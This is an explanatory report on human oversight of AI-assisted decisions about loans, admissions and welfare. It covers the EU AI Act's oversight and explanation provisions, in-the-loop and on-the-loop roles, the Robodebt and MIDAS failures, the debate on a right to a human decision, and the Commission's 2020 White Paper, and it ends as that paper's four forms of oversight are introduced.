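# Human oversight of high-stakes AI decisions: the reasons, the EU's rules and the evidence

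## What it means to require a human in an AI-assisted decision

Human oversight of AI is a person's ability to understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. Many laws and policies require it when a system helps to decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or a university place. One such law is the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024. The requirement can mean different things because a person can be involved at several points in a decision, with different powers at each.

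A university that uses an AI system to score applications can involve people at several stages. Before applications arrive, someone has to decide what the system scores, how much the score counts, and what score is low enough to rule an application out. Once scoring starts, an admissions officer may have to approve each score before it has any effect. Alternatively, scores may take effect without approval while a member of staff monitors the system and can correct a score or switch the system off. After decisions are sent, a rejected applicant may appeal to someone who reads the file afresh. The university could truthfully say that a human is involved whether it has all of these people or only one of them.

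### Systems that advise and systems that decide

Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, runs a system of this kind. Applicants write four short essays, and until 2025 two people read and scored each one, as Fortune (2025) reported. Now one person and one AI model do it. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Under the old system, a third person read it only if the first two differed by more than four points. Admissions staff alone make the final decisions. The university had 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. At four essays each, the model would replace about 230,000 human readings.

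This system is advisory. Unusually, the model's score is used to check the human reader's, and a person settles disagreements. But the model's score still affects how much human attention an applicant gets, because no second person reads the essay when the two scores are within two points of each other.

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a September 2026 case involving a competition for cybersecurity research grants, funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation. An AI tool rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, so the tool made the decision for those applicants.

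Many systems fall between advising and deciding. At the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, an AI system is the first reader of about 5,000 applications a year, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges article *AI will now read your medical school application*. A system like this only advises if staff go on to read every file. But if they start at the top of the ranking and stop when the interview slots run out, the system in effect rejects applicants with low scores.

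The AI Act draws little distinction at this stage between AI systems that advise and those that decide. *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists both recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system, and the duty to inform people in *Article 26* of the same edition covers systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions". Calling a system advisory therefore does not by itself take it outside the law.

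### Verification, oversight and agency

Human verification is a person's check of a particular AI output, before or after it takes effect. It is narrower than oversight, and the AI Act treats it as an additional requirement. *Article 14* in the European Commission's edition, the Act's main provision on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, whose use is subject to special legal duties because they can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, but not that they look at every output. The article adds a check of each case only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

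So oversight is possible without verification. A data analyst at the university might never open an application but still notice that scores for applicants from rural schools fell sharply after a software update, and halt the system until someone finds out why.

There can also be verification without oversight. A clerk might have to confirm every score, with ninety seconds for each file and no information about how the system reached its result. She must justify any departure from the score in writing, and her manager counts how often she departs from it. She cannot suspend the system. She may well catch a transcript that belongs to a different applicant, but she cannot find out that the model itself is bad, or do anything about it if she suspects so. More time would help her, though perhaps less than one would hope, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when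 other evidence should have led to a different answer.

The clerk lacks agency, which here means the ability to make informed choices instead of being steered by a system. Human agency matters both for the people who decide and for those they decide about. Policy documents tend to group it with oversight. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, list "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. Under this requirement, AI systems should let people make informed decisions and should be subject to proper oversight mechanisms. The AI Act's preamble adopts the phrase. In *Recital 27*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it means that AI serves people as a tool, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control.

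The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Agency* gives a more concrete list of what agency requires in practice: the right to decide, controls that a person can really use, access to an explanation, and a way to appeal against or override the result. The clerk has a limited form of control and very little else on that list. The applicant's agency is a separate matter, because even an experienced officer with full power to override the score does nothing for the agency of an applicant who never learns that there was a score. An explanation and a route of appeal would restore some of that applicant's agency, even if the university didn't change how it makes the first decision.

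### In the loop and on the loop

The usual term for this is "human in the loop", which has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. A person who labels training images and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation may both be called humans in the loop, although their roles have almost nothing in common. "Human on the loop" usually describes someone who supervises a system and can step in. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI drew roughly similar distinctions between four forms of oversight.

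In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining human involvement by its causal role in a decision rather than by the picture of a loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. This involvement is constitutive because the person helps make the decision, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they can prevent, change or override one. This involvement is corrective, and the paper compares it to a switch.

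An easy way to apply the test is to imagine that the admissions officer is out sick. The officer is in the loop if offers and rejections stop going out, and at most on the loop if they go out as usual.

Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind when a decision no longer needs a person's approval and instead takes effect unless a person vetoes it. An older and influential scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, places the two arrangements one level apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human limited time for a veto. If a score in the admissions office counts only when an officer approves it, a busy week creates a backlog, but if it counts at midnight unless an officer objects, the same week produces decisions that nobody has read.

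A compulsory sign-off counts as being in the loop, however routine it has become, but a supervisor who watches and lets a score stand makes no causal difference to that score. Baum and Laux still think the watching matters, because the supervisor would have intervened if the score had been bad. They think much of effective oversight consists of this readiness to intervene.

They also sort on-the-loop involvement by timing. It is synchronous when the person can step in before the output takes effect, even if the review happens in batches some days later. It is asynchronous when the person reviews decisions already made and can only improve future ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studies an asynchronous case, in which tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers long after the students have received them. Involvement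 is anticipatory when the person sets limits in advance. This differs from ordinary design work mainly because the person can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits.

The people in the university example fit into this scheme as follows.

| What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing | Type of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the scoring rules and revises them | The system runs on the existing rules | On the loop, anticipatory |
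| Approves each score | No decision comes out | In the loop |
| Watches scores before they take effect | The scores stand | On the loop, synchronous |
| Reviews last year's scores | Next year's system has the same faults | On the loop, asynchronous |
| Hears an appeal | The rejection stands | Depends on where the process ends |

Appeals are hard to classify. If the decision process includes the period for appeals, the person who hears them is on the loop and can still correct the result. If the process ended with the rejection letter, the appeal is a new process and the same person is in its loop. Baum and Laux accept that their categories depend on where one says the process begins and ends. An organisation can therefore describe the same arrangement in two ways, and will probably choose the more flattering one.

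Their most contestable claim is that human oversight, in the AI Act's sense, is always a form of on-the-loop involvement. In their view, an overseer is systematically prepared, can monitor the system and intervene, and thereby substantially reduces its risks. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They conclude that good supervision under Article 14 of the Act may protect people better than the mere presence of a human, which Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, seems at first sight to require.

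The point about the clicking approver is convincing, but the claim that oversight as such belongs on the loop fits the official texts less well. The 2019 guidelines name human-in-the-loop as one way to achieve oversight. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias "in particular" where a system gives recommendations for decisions that people take, so it covers overseers who work alongside the decision-maker or are the decision-maker. Baum and Laux answer that one person can hold both roles. They regard this as a problem for designers to reduce, since someone who keeps a process running tends to lose the distance needed to criticise it. An independent colleague who reviews the overall pattern of decisions would help, and so would a system that shows the officer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

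Another complication is how the person thinks. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score beside her own reading of a case with an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been formed entirely by the alerts of the system he supervises. The judge could have reached her view without the machine, but the clinician could not have reached his, even when he overrides it. An admissions officer who has used model scores for ten years might end up closer to the clinician, though an organisation chart would not show this.

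### Provider, deployer, overseer and affected person

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a software company sells the scoring system to a university, the company is the provider and the university is the deployer. One organisation can be both, as Virginia Tech would be under the EU's definitions, because its own researchers developed its essay model. People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers, so a student who asks a chatbot where to apply is not one.

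The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to check and, where needed, override the system. The word is a convenient label and is not among the 68 definitions in the Act's 2024 text. Article 26 refers to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece on the technology site The Next Web, complains that nobody says who exactly this person is. This is true, partly because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. At a university, the overseer could be an admissions officer, a professor or someone in the IT department, and each would notice very different mistakes.

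The affected person is the one the deployer makes a decision about, here the applicant. *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition gives affected persons a right, in certain cases, to an explanation from the deployer, so an applicant would write to the university. The company that made the software may know far more about how the score was produced, but the article does not require it to answer.

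### Which EU documents bind

EU documents on human oversight differ in legal force. A white paper contains proposals meant to start a debate, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, and is not binding. The AI Act is a regulation, a law that is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state without national legislation, according to the European Commission's overview of EU law.

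A Commission guideline explains how the Commission interprets a law, usually with examples, and is not binding. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, expressly states that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system are not binding. The 2019 ethics guidelines are not binding either, but they set out principles rather than interpreting the AI Act, which did not yet exist.

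A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards body. Harmonised standards are those written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following them is voluntary, but the AI Act creates a strong incentive to do so. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

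Binding law can also change before it takes effect. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the amendment postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act by 16 months. The list covers eight areas, including education, so a university in the EU that scores its applicants by machine now has until December 2027 to comply.

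## Why a person should decide, and the case against

People want a human involved in AI-assisted decisions for different reasons, and the reason determines what that person needs. Someone who is there to catch mistakes needs time, training and access to the file, while someone who is there to take the blame needs little more than to be named as responsible. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. A person can correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry legal and moral responsibility. A person can also slow the process down, link the system to its users, preserve a human job, or simply show that something has been done about the risks. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve this last purpose.

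Lawmakers rarely say what purpose they want human oversight to serve. Five arguments for it come up most often. The arguments about errors and unusual circumstances depend on the person improving the result. Those about dignity, responsibility and the chance to object could hold even if the person does not improve it.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

The simplest argument for having a person decide is that automated systems make mistakes, and that a person who reviews the case can catch some of them and will correct more errors than she introduces. Michigan's unemployment agency showed what can happen without that review. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for benefit fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often nobody checked. If people didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these findings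 were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud finding.

The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers achieved. A process in which 44 of every 100 accusations are wrong is also still dreadful. The Michigan case is good evidence that a human can improve a terrible system, but much weaker evidence about a good system, where reviewers have fewer mistakes to find and more correct results to wrongly overturn.

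The American legal scholar Aziz Huq is the best-known opponent of a general right to have a human decide. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. Crootof and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which lawmakers add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, automation changes the human's work, often into long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly.

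Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer need not be better than the machine overall. A clerk who notices that a transcript belongs to another applicant has caught an error, even if she would predict students' grades less accurately than the model does. This is a good reply, but it supports only a check for particular errors that people are known to spot, and somebody has to show for each system that such errors exist and that reviewers find them.

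### Robodebt, a check removed

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the usual example of what goes wrong when a government takes people out of a decision. The scheme looked for welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the system spread the year's income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income while he was on benefits. His A$26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 each, so he seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight that he claimed.

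Staff used to investigate such mismatches before the department claimed any money back. Under Robodebt, the department largely left recipients to disprove the figure. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a party summary that draws on the official inquiry, puts the total at A$1.7 billion in debts claimed from 453,000 people, with 20,000 notices a week at the peak in 2017. After refunds and other expenses, the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

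The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. It described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel*). It also found the system "extremely rigid", because its coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them (reported in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). One lawyer took the report's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", although he noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

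This is about half right, because a human decision-maker would have slowed the scheme and perhaps caught errors, but could not have made the method lawful. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) stress in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the basic method was illegal as well as flawed. Staff ordered to average incomes would have produced the same unlawful debts, but more slowly, which matters when a scheme can send out 20,000 notices in a week. A caseworker who was free to ring an employer might also have found that the man had no job in the months in question.

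Many of the people who failed were senior. The Australian Government's *Government Response* repeats the Commissioner's verdict that Robodebt showed how things go wrong through "venality, incompetence and cowardice". The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations fully or in principle, iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. They include a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

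### Circumstances that the rules left out

Whoever writes a rule or trains a model has to guess in advance what will matter in a case. Usually the guess is good enough. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give blood if necessary. The estimate is right for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who knows the patient can see this and adjust the estimate.

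Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes how Universal Credit, a welfare benefit in the United Kingdom, counted the wages a claimant received in a calendar month and ignored how often the employer paid. The government had chosen this method because it was easier to automate. Someone paid twice in one month appeared to earn double and could lose most of the benefit. Any official who saw the payslips would have understood the problem.

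This argument supports a human decision-maker only if that person has the power to make an exception as well as see the problem. In 2021 a software update at the French benefits agency CAF left people with debts they did not owe. A woman in Poitiers reached a caseworker, who recognised the software error but could not correct it in the system. A journalist with a similar debt also reached a caseworker, and the agency cancelled hers.

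Such power also makes decisions less consistent. Huq's example is criminal sentencing in the United States, where federal judges once had to follow a simple formula, the sentencing guidelines. From 2005 the Supreme Court let them depart from it. Differences between judges then grew sharply, in some places almost doubling, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes the same dilemma for teachers, police officers and social workers, who must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's situation. Huq adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count. If a benefit depends only on age and income, an applicant's moving story cannot change the outcome, even if a person makes the decision.

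Where the law uses an open standard, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, the argument for human judgement is stronger. But it used to rely on the fact that officials could read a letter while software could read only a fixed set of variables, and that difference has shrunk. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law site AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for disputed unemployment benefits. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs or revises it. The plan is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee may not be able to read the claimant's account in that time, though the tool has read it.

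### Being judged by someone who can answer

Many people feel that a machine should not decide whether they go to prison or keep their home, even if it would decide correctly. The underlying argument is that respect for a person requires somebody to consider her as a person, and software only processes data about her. This argument has roots in Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the strong version, a human's presence in itself makes the decision more humane. In the weaker version, the human matters because he listens, takes account of the particular situation, and gives the person a chance to push back.

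Huq replies that human decisions can be humiliating too. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. He mentions users of the therapy chatbot Woebot who found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". He suspects that the demand for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children will not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic essay on Huq's article, also says that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

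In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to arguments that start from how bad human decisions are. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Public opinion gives this some support. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people thought a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. It mattered far more to them, though, whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third party.

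Huq's examples seem to show that some people would rather not face an official, which is a reason to offer a choice. They do not show that being heard by another person is a trivial thing to want. Still, no experiment could settle the stronger version of the argument, that a human presence is respectful in itself, and the weaker version is open to the reply that a machine might one day listen and answer well enough. Neither version justifies review by the referee with five minutes, because an applicant gains little dignity from a human who has not read her file.

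### Somebody must be responsible

When a decision ruins someone's life, somebody should have to explain it, compensate for it and perhaps lose their job. Software can't do any of this in a way that would satisfy the victim. The argument is that if a person makes or approves the decision, there is always someone to hold responsible, and that person will take more care.

But the person with responsibility may have had no control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human in an automated system can do the reverse, taking the blame to protect the technology and the people behind it. *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on her idea, gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane,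 and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

Crootof and colleagues add the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let one steering station take control from another without the crew noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system to its destroyers.

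Something similar happened in Detroit after police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green recounts that the three technology companies involved blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy" work. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did a bad job, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

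Someone still needs to be responsible, but Elish's objection shows that the nearest human is often the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues would hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, but few clerks have all four. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article on AI and liability, proposes moving legal liability from the human in the loop to people in the organisations that create AI products. That seems the better conclusion, but it means that the argument from responsibility gives little support to having a human check each case. A university could meet the need for responsibility by making the head of admissions answerable for the scoring system, even if she never opens an application.

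### A decision that one can dispute

A government that takes away someone's benefit claims authority over her, and she has less reason to accept that authority if she cannot dispute the decision. To dispute it, she needs to know the reasons for it and have access to someone who can change it. Building on this idea, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general rules on how organisations build and test AI. They would model this right on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure.

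Robodebt also failed here because its letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not assess whether it was wrong, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. A Dutch court found a similar fault in SyRI, a system that scored people for their risk of benefit and tax fraud. According to Human Rights Watch, the court ruled in 2020 that the secrecy of the calculation made the scores impossible to challenge and so violated the right to privacy.

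Huq objects that wealth, education and confidence are probably better predictors of who appeals than innocence is. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. But if everyone had access to such an official, applicants whom the system had correctly refused could appeal too, and the official could not easily tell the honest from the dishonest. If a dishonest applicant wins, a needier one may go without. Green similarly argues that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or the means to use it.

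These are good reasons to help people appeal and to check decisions that nobody has appealed against, but weaker reasons to do without appeals, because a challenge can expose a fault that affects everyone. The Dutch government stopped using SyRI after losing in court, and Michigan changed its procedure after the class action. Huq wants repairs to the whole system instead of "retail" corrections to single cases, but in both examples the repair began with people who objected. They needed lawyers and a court, however, and talking to an official by telephone would probably not have been enough.

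The argument also leaves largely open who should make the first decision. A machine could make it, as long as the applicant receives reasons and can appeal to someone with the power to reverse it.

### Huq's alternative

Huq limits his argument to governments that use predictive tools at high volume, with plenty of past data, to hand out benefits or burdens. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and accepts that many existing government tools are badly flawed. But he thinks the remedy for a flawed tool is a better one. In his view, Taylor's complaint should be that a bad system classified her, since every system makes some mistakes and even criminal courts operate knowing that they will convict some innocent people. He therefore tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data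 and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open what it would have to do to respect privacy, equality and fair procedure.

His exception for ethical decisions may be larger than it looks. Predicting which applicants will graduate is an empirical matter, but whether a university should prefer them to applicants who have overcome more is a question of values, and an admissions score usually mixes the two. He also sets a demanding test by asking for a justification from first principles. Shany (2023), who examines whether there should be a new human right to a human decision, notes that moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support all helped earlier new rights win recognition. Widespread unease about machine decisions gives the proposed right some support under that looser standard.

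Adam-Prassl (2026) shares Huq's scepticism. *The Right to a Human Decision* considers the European version of the right and the reasons for it, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He argues that a focus on humans in the loop alone can no longer foster human agency, and he wants the law to do so in other ways rather than rely on better machines.

### When the machine knows more than its reviewer

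Huq wrote when a typical government algorithm was a fairly crude predictor. The problem is sharper when the machine is far better than the expert who is supposed to check it. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 80% of a set of very difficult cases, and a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 40% of them.

Now the hospital asks this physician to review the AI's diagnoses, 20% of which are wrong. Even if she would have gotten every one of those cases right, there are three times as many cases where only the AI is right (60% of the total) as cases where only she is (20%). If she overrules the AI whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. Green sees a basic contradiction in oversight policies, in that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to control the quality of the predictions.

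The reviewer may still be useful, because she can check an answer without working it out afresh. She may notice that the AI has misread a laboratory value or that the record on the screen belongs to another patient. The example also applies poorly to some other fields, such as university admissions, where decisions aren't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is. But where there is a right answer and the AI is right more often than the reviewer, a general power to overrule it on a hunch will do harm.

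### Oversight as an excuse

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that most evidence contradicts the assumption that people can do what these policies require. His more original claim is that the policies also do harm, because they legitimize the use of tools that nobody should use.

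Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 judgment in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to have it, and if it is allowed to, the doubts matter. Austria's employment service was similarly inconsistent, praising its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then calling the result a mere "second opinion" for staff to review when critics complained.

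Green wants to move the scrutiny to before an agency adopts a tool, and to make the agency publish a written case for it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely handle a decision that needs little discretion, and an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. For cases between these extremes, the default is a human decision, unless research shows that the algorithm improves it.

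If the plan includes human oversight, the agency must also show that the oversight works. Green suggests experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body then decides on the plan. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

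Under this proposal, the department behind Robodebt would have had to explain in public, before sending the first letter, why a yearly average showed what someone earned in a given fortnight, and any welfare lawyer could have rebutted the explanation. But a council can approve an unjust tool, perhaps readily if the people it harms are unpopular, and officials who mislead their ministers might mislead the public as well. Advance approval also doesn't help a person whose case turns out to be an exception, so Green's review cannot replace appeals. It is best understood as a way to decide whether to use a system at all, a question that human oversight was never suited to answer.

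### What a perfect machine would leave

One way to sort the arguments is to imagine a machine that always reaches the result a fair and fully informed official would.

| Argument | Must the person improve accuracy? | With a perfect machine |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Yes, by correcting more than she spoils | Fails |
| Unusual circumstances | Yes, in the unusual cases | Fails, unless fair officials could disagree about the result |
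| Dignity | No | The strong version survives; the weaker one survives unless the machine can also listen and answer |
| Responsibility | No | Survives for those who choose the system and its aims |
| Contestability | Partly, since appeals should correct errors | Survives as a right to reasons and to challenge the rule |

Contestability would still matter if the machine made no errors, because an applicant could not tell from her decision letter whether the machine was perfect or bad. She would need reasons and an independent check to find out. She might also accept that the machine applied the rule faithfully but think the rule unjust, as Universal Credit claimants could have done.

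Unusual circumstances can also raise questions that have no single right answer for a machine to find. Two fair officials with all the facts may still disagree about whether a student's illness excuses a poor year. Someone has to choose, either a person in each case or whoever writes the machine's instructions for all of them.

Only the strong version of the dignity argument implies that every decision needs a human, however capable the machine is. Its supporters have to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to have a human decide. Most patients would probably accept none in a diagnosis. The answer is less obvious for a prison sentence, where a defendant might reasonably prefer a human judge even if that meant a higher risk of error.

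## The 2020 White Paper and its four forms of human oversight

If a diagnosis and a prison sentence call for different kinds of human involvement, a law that covers both has to allow for the difference. It also has to set out which uses of AI need human oversight. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first tried to do both in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020. The paper gave two tests for identifying high-risk uses and four examples of how people could oversee them.

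### From voluntary guidelines to a plan for a law

The Commission took the idea of oversight from the ethics guidelines that its expert group had presented in April 2019. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper endorsing those guidelines, called it "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases to have a human in the loop for every decision. Besides the human in the loop and the human on the loop, it named a third role, the human in command, who oversees everything the system does, including its social and economic effects, and decides whether and when to use it.

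The Commission already thought that supervision should depend on the stakes. A system that might recommend an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose cancer. The Commission also thought that the less a human could oversee a system, the more testing it needed.

The guidelines came with a checklist, which more than 350 organisations tried out by December 2019. According to the European Commission, their feedback showed that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The new law would fill this gap.

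The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubted that there was a gap. EDPS (2020) argued that the GDPR already covers all three requirements wherever an organisation processes personal data. For human oversight, it cited Article 22, on solely automated decisions, and the general duty of accountability. But the same opinion welcomed the White Paper's oversight requirement for going further than Article 22, so the plan would add something even by the Supervisor's account. The GDPR also does little to protect pedestrians from being hit by driverless cars, because that danger does not come from the use of their personal data.

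The Commission had other reasons to act. It feared that national schemes would split the EU market. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. The Commission also worried that people could not find out how an AI-assisted decision was made, and so could not challenge it. Finally, it wanted Europeans to use more AI and saw lack of trust as a main obstacle. It considered it "essential" that public administrations and hospitals rapidly begin to use the technology.

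The digital rights group Access Now (2020) called this "a complete reversal of priorities". It said the EU should put protecting rights first, not use it as a way to get people to accept AI. The order matters for oversight because a reviewer can reassure people without catching any errors.

### Two tests for high risk

The Commission wanted the new duties to apply only to high-risk uses, to avoid burdening companies, especially small ones, out of proportion to the risk. A use would generally have to meet two tests. The first was that it belonged to a sector where significant risks could be expected, and the law would list every such sector. The Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. A footnote added that the public sector could include asylum, migration, border control, the courts, social security and employment services.

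The use itself also had to be likely to create significant risks. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on people: a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or an effect that people could not reasonably avoid.

The Commission gives a hospital appointment system as its example of a use that meets only the sector test. Healthcare may be a risky sector, but a flaw in the scheduling software will "normally" not be serious enough to justify legislation. "Normally" is needed because some scheduling systems carry greater risks. One that books the next free slot can waste a patient's morning, but one that ranks patients by urgency could delay a cancer diagnosis. The ranking system would probably meet the second test, even if the hospital called it scheduling.

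Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission named AI in recruitment and in situations that affect workers' rights, because work matters so much to people and the EU already had laws on equal treatment in employment. It also named remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance, and said that uses affecting consumers could be added.

The Commission proposed duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight, with a compliance check before a system reached the market. For all other AI systems, it proposed only a voluntary label in addition to existing law.

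BEUC (2020), the European consumer organisation, found regulation by sector "confusing and unsuitable". It asked why the law should treat two decisions differently if both use the same parameters and techniques and are harmful because of a biased algorithm. Suppose a company sells one ranking tool to employers and to universities. Recruitment always counts as high-risk, so job applicants would get human oversight, but university applicants would get it only if education were on the list of sectors.

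The EDPS would have kept the sector only as a sign that someone should assess a system's risk. The assessment would follow criteria already used under the GDPR, such as whether the system scores people, whether those people are vulnerable, and how much data it processes. Under these criteria, an admissions score would be flagged as a possible risk in any sector.

BEUC also thought the definition was circular, since it explained high risk in terms of significant risk and defined neither. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) approved of the risk-based approach in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank in Freiburg, but they also asked when a risk was "significant" and who would decide. They thought that a legal effect alone should not be enough to make a system high-risk. A parking fine has a legal effect, for example, but few people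 would consider a system that issues parking fines as risky as one that diagnoses cancer.

### Four forms of oversight

The European Commission considered human involvement necessary for every high-risk use, but thought the type and degree of involvement should depend on the system's purpose and its effects on people. It described four forms of oversight and said there could be others.

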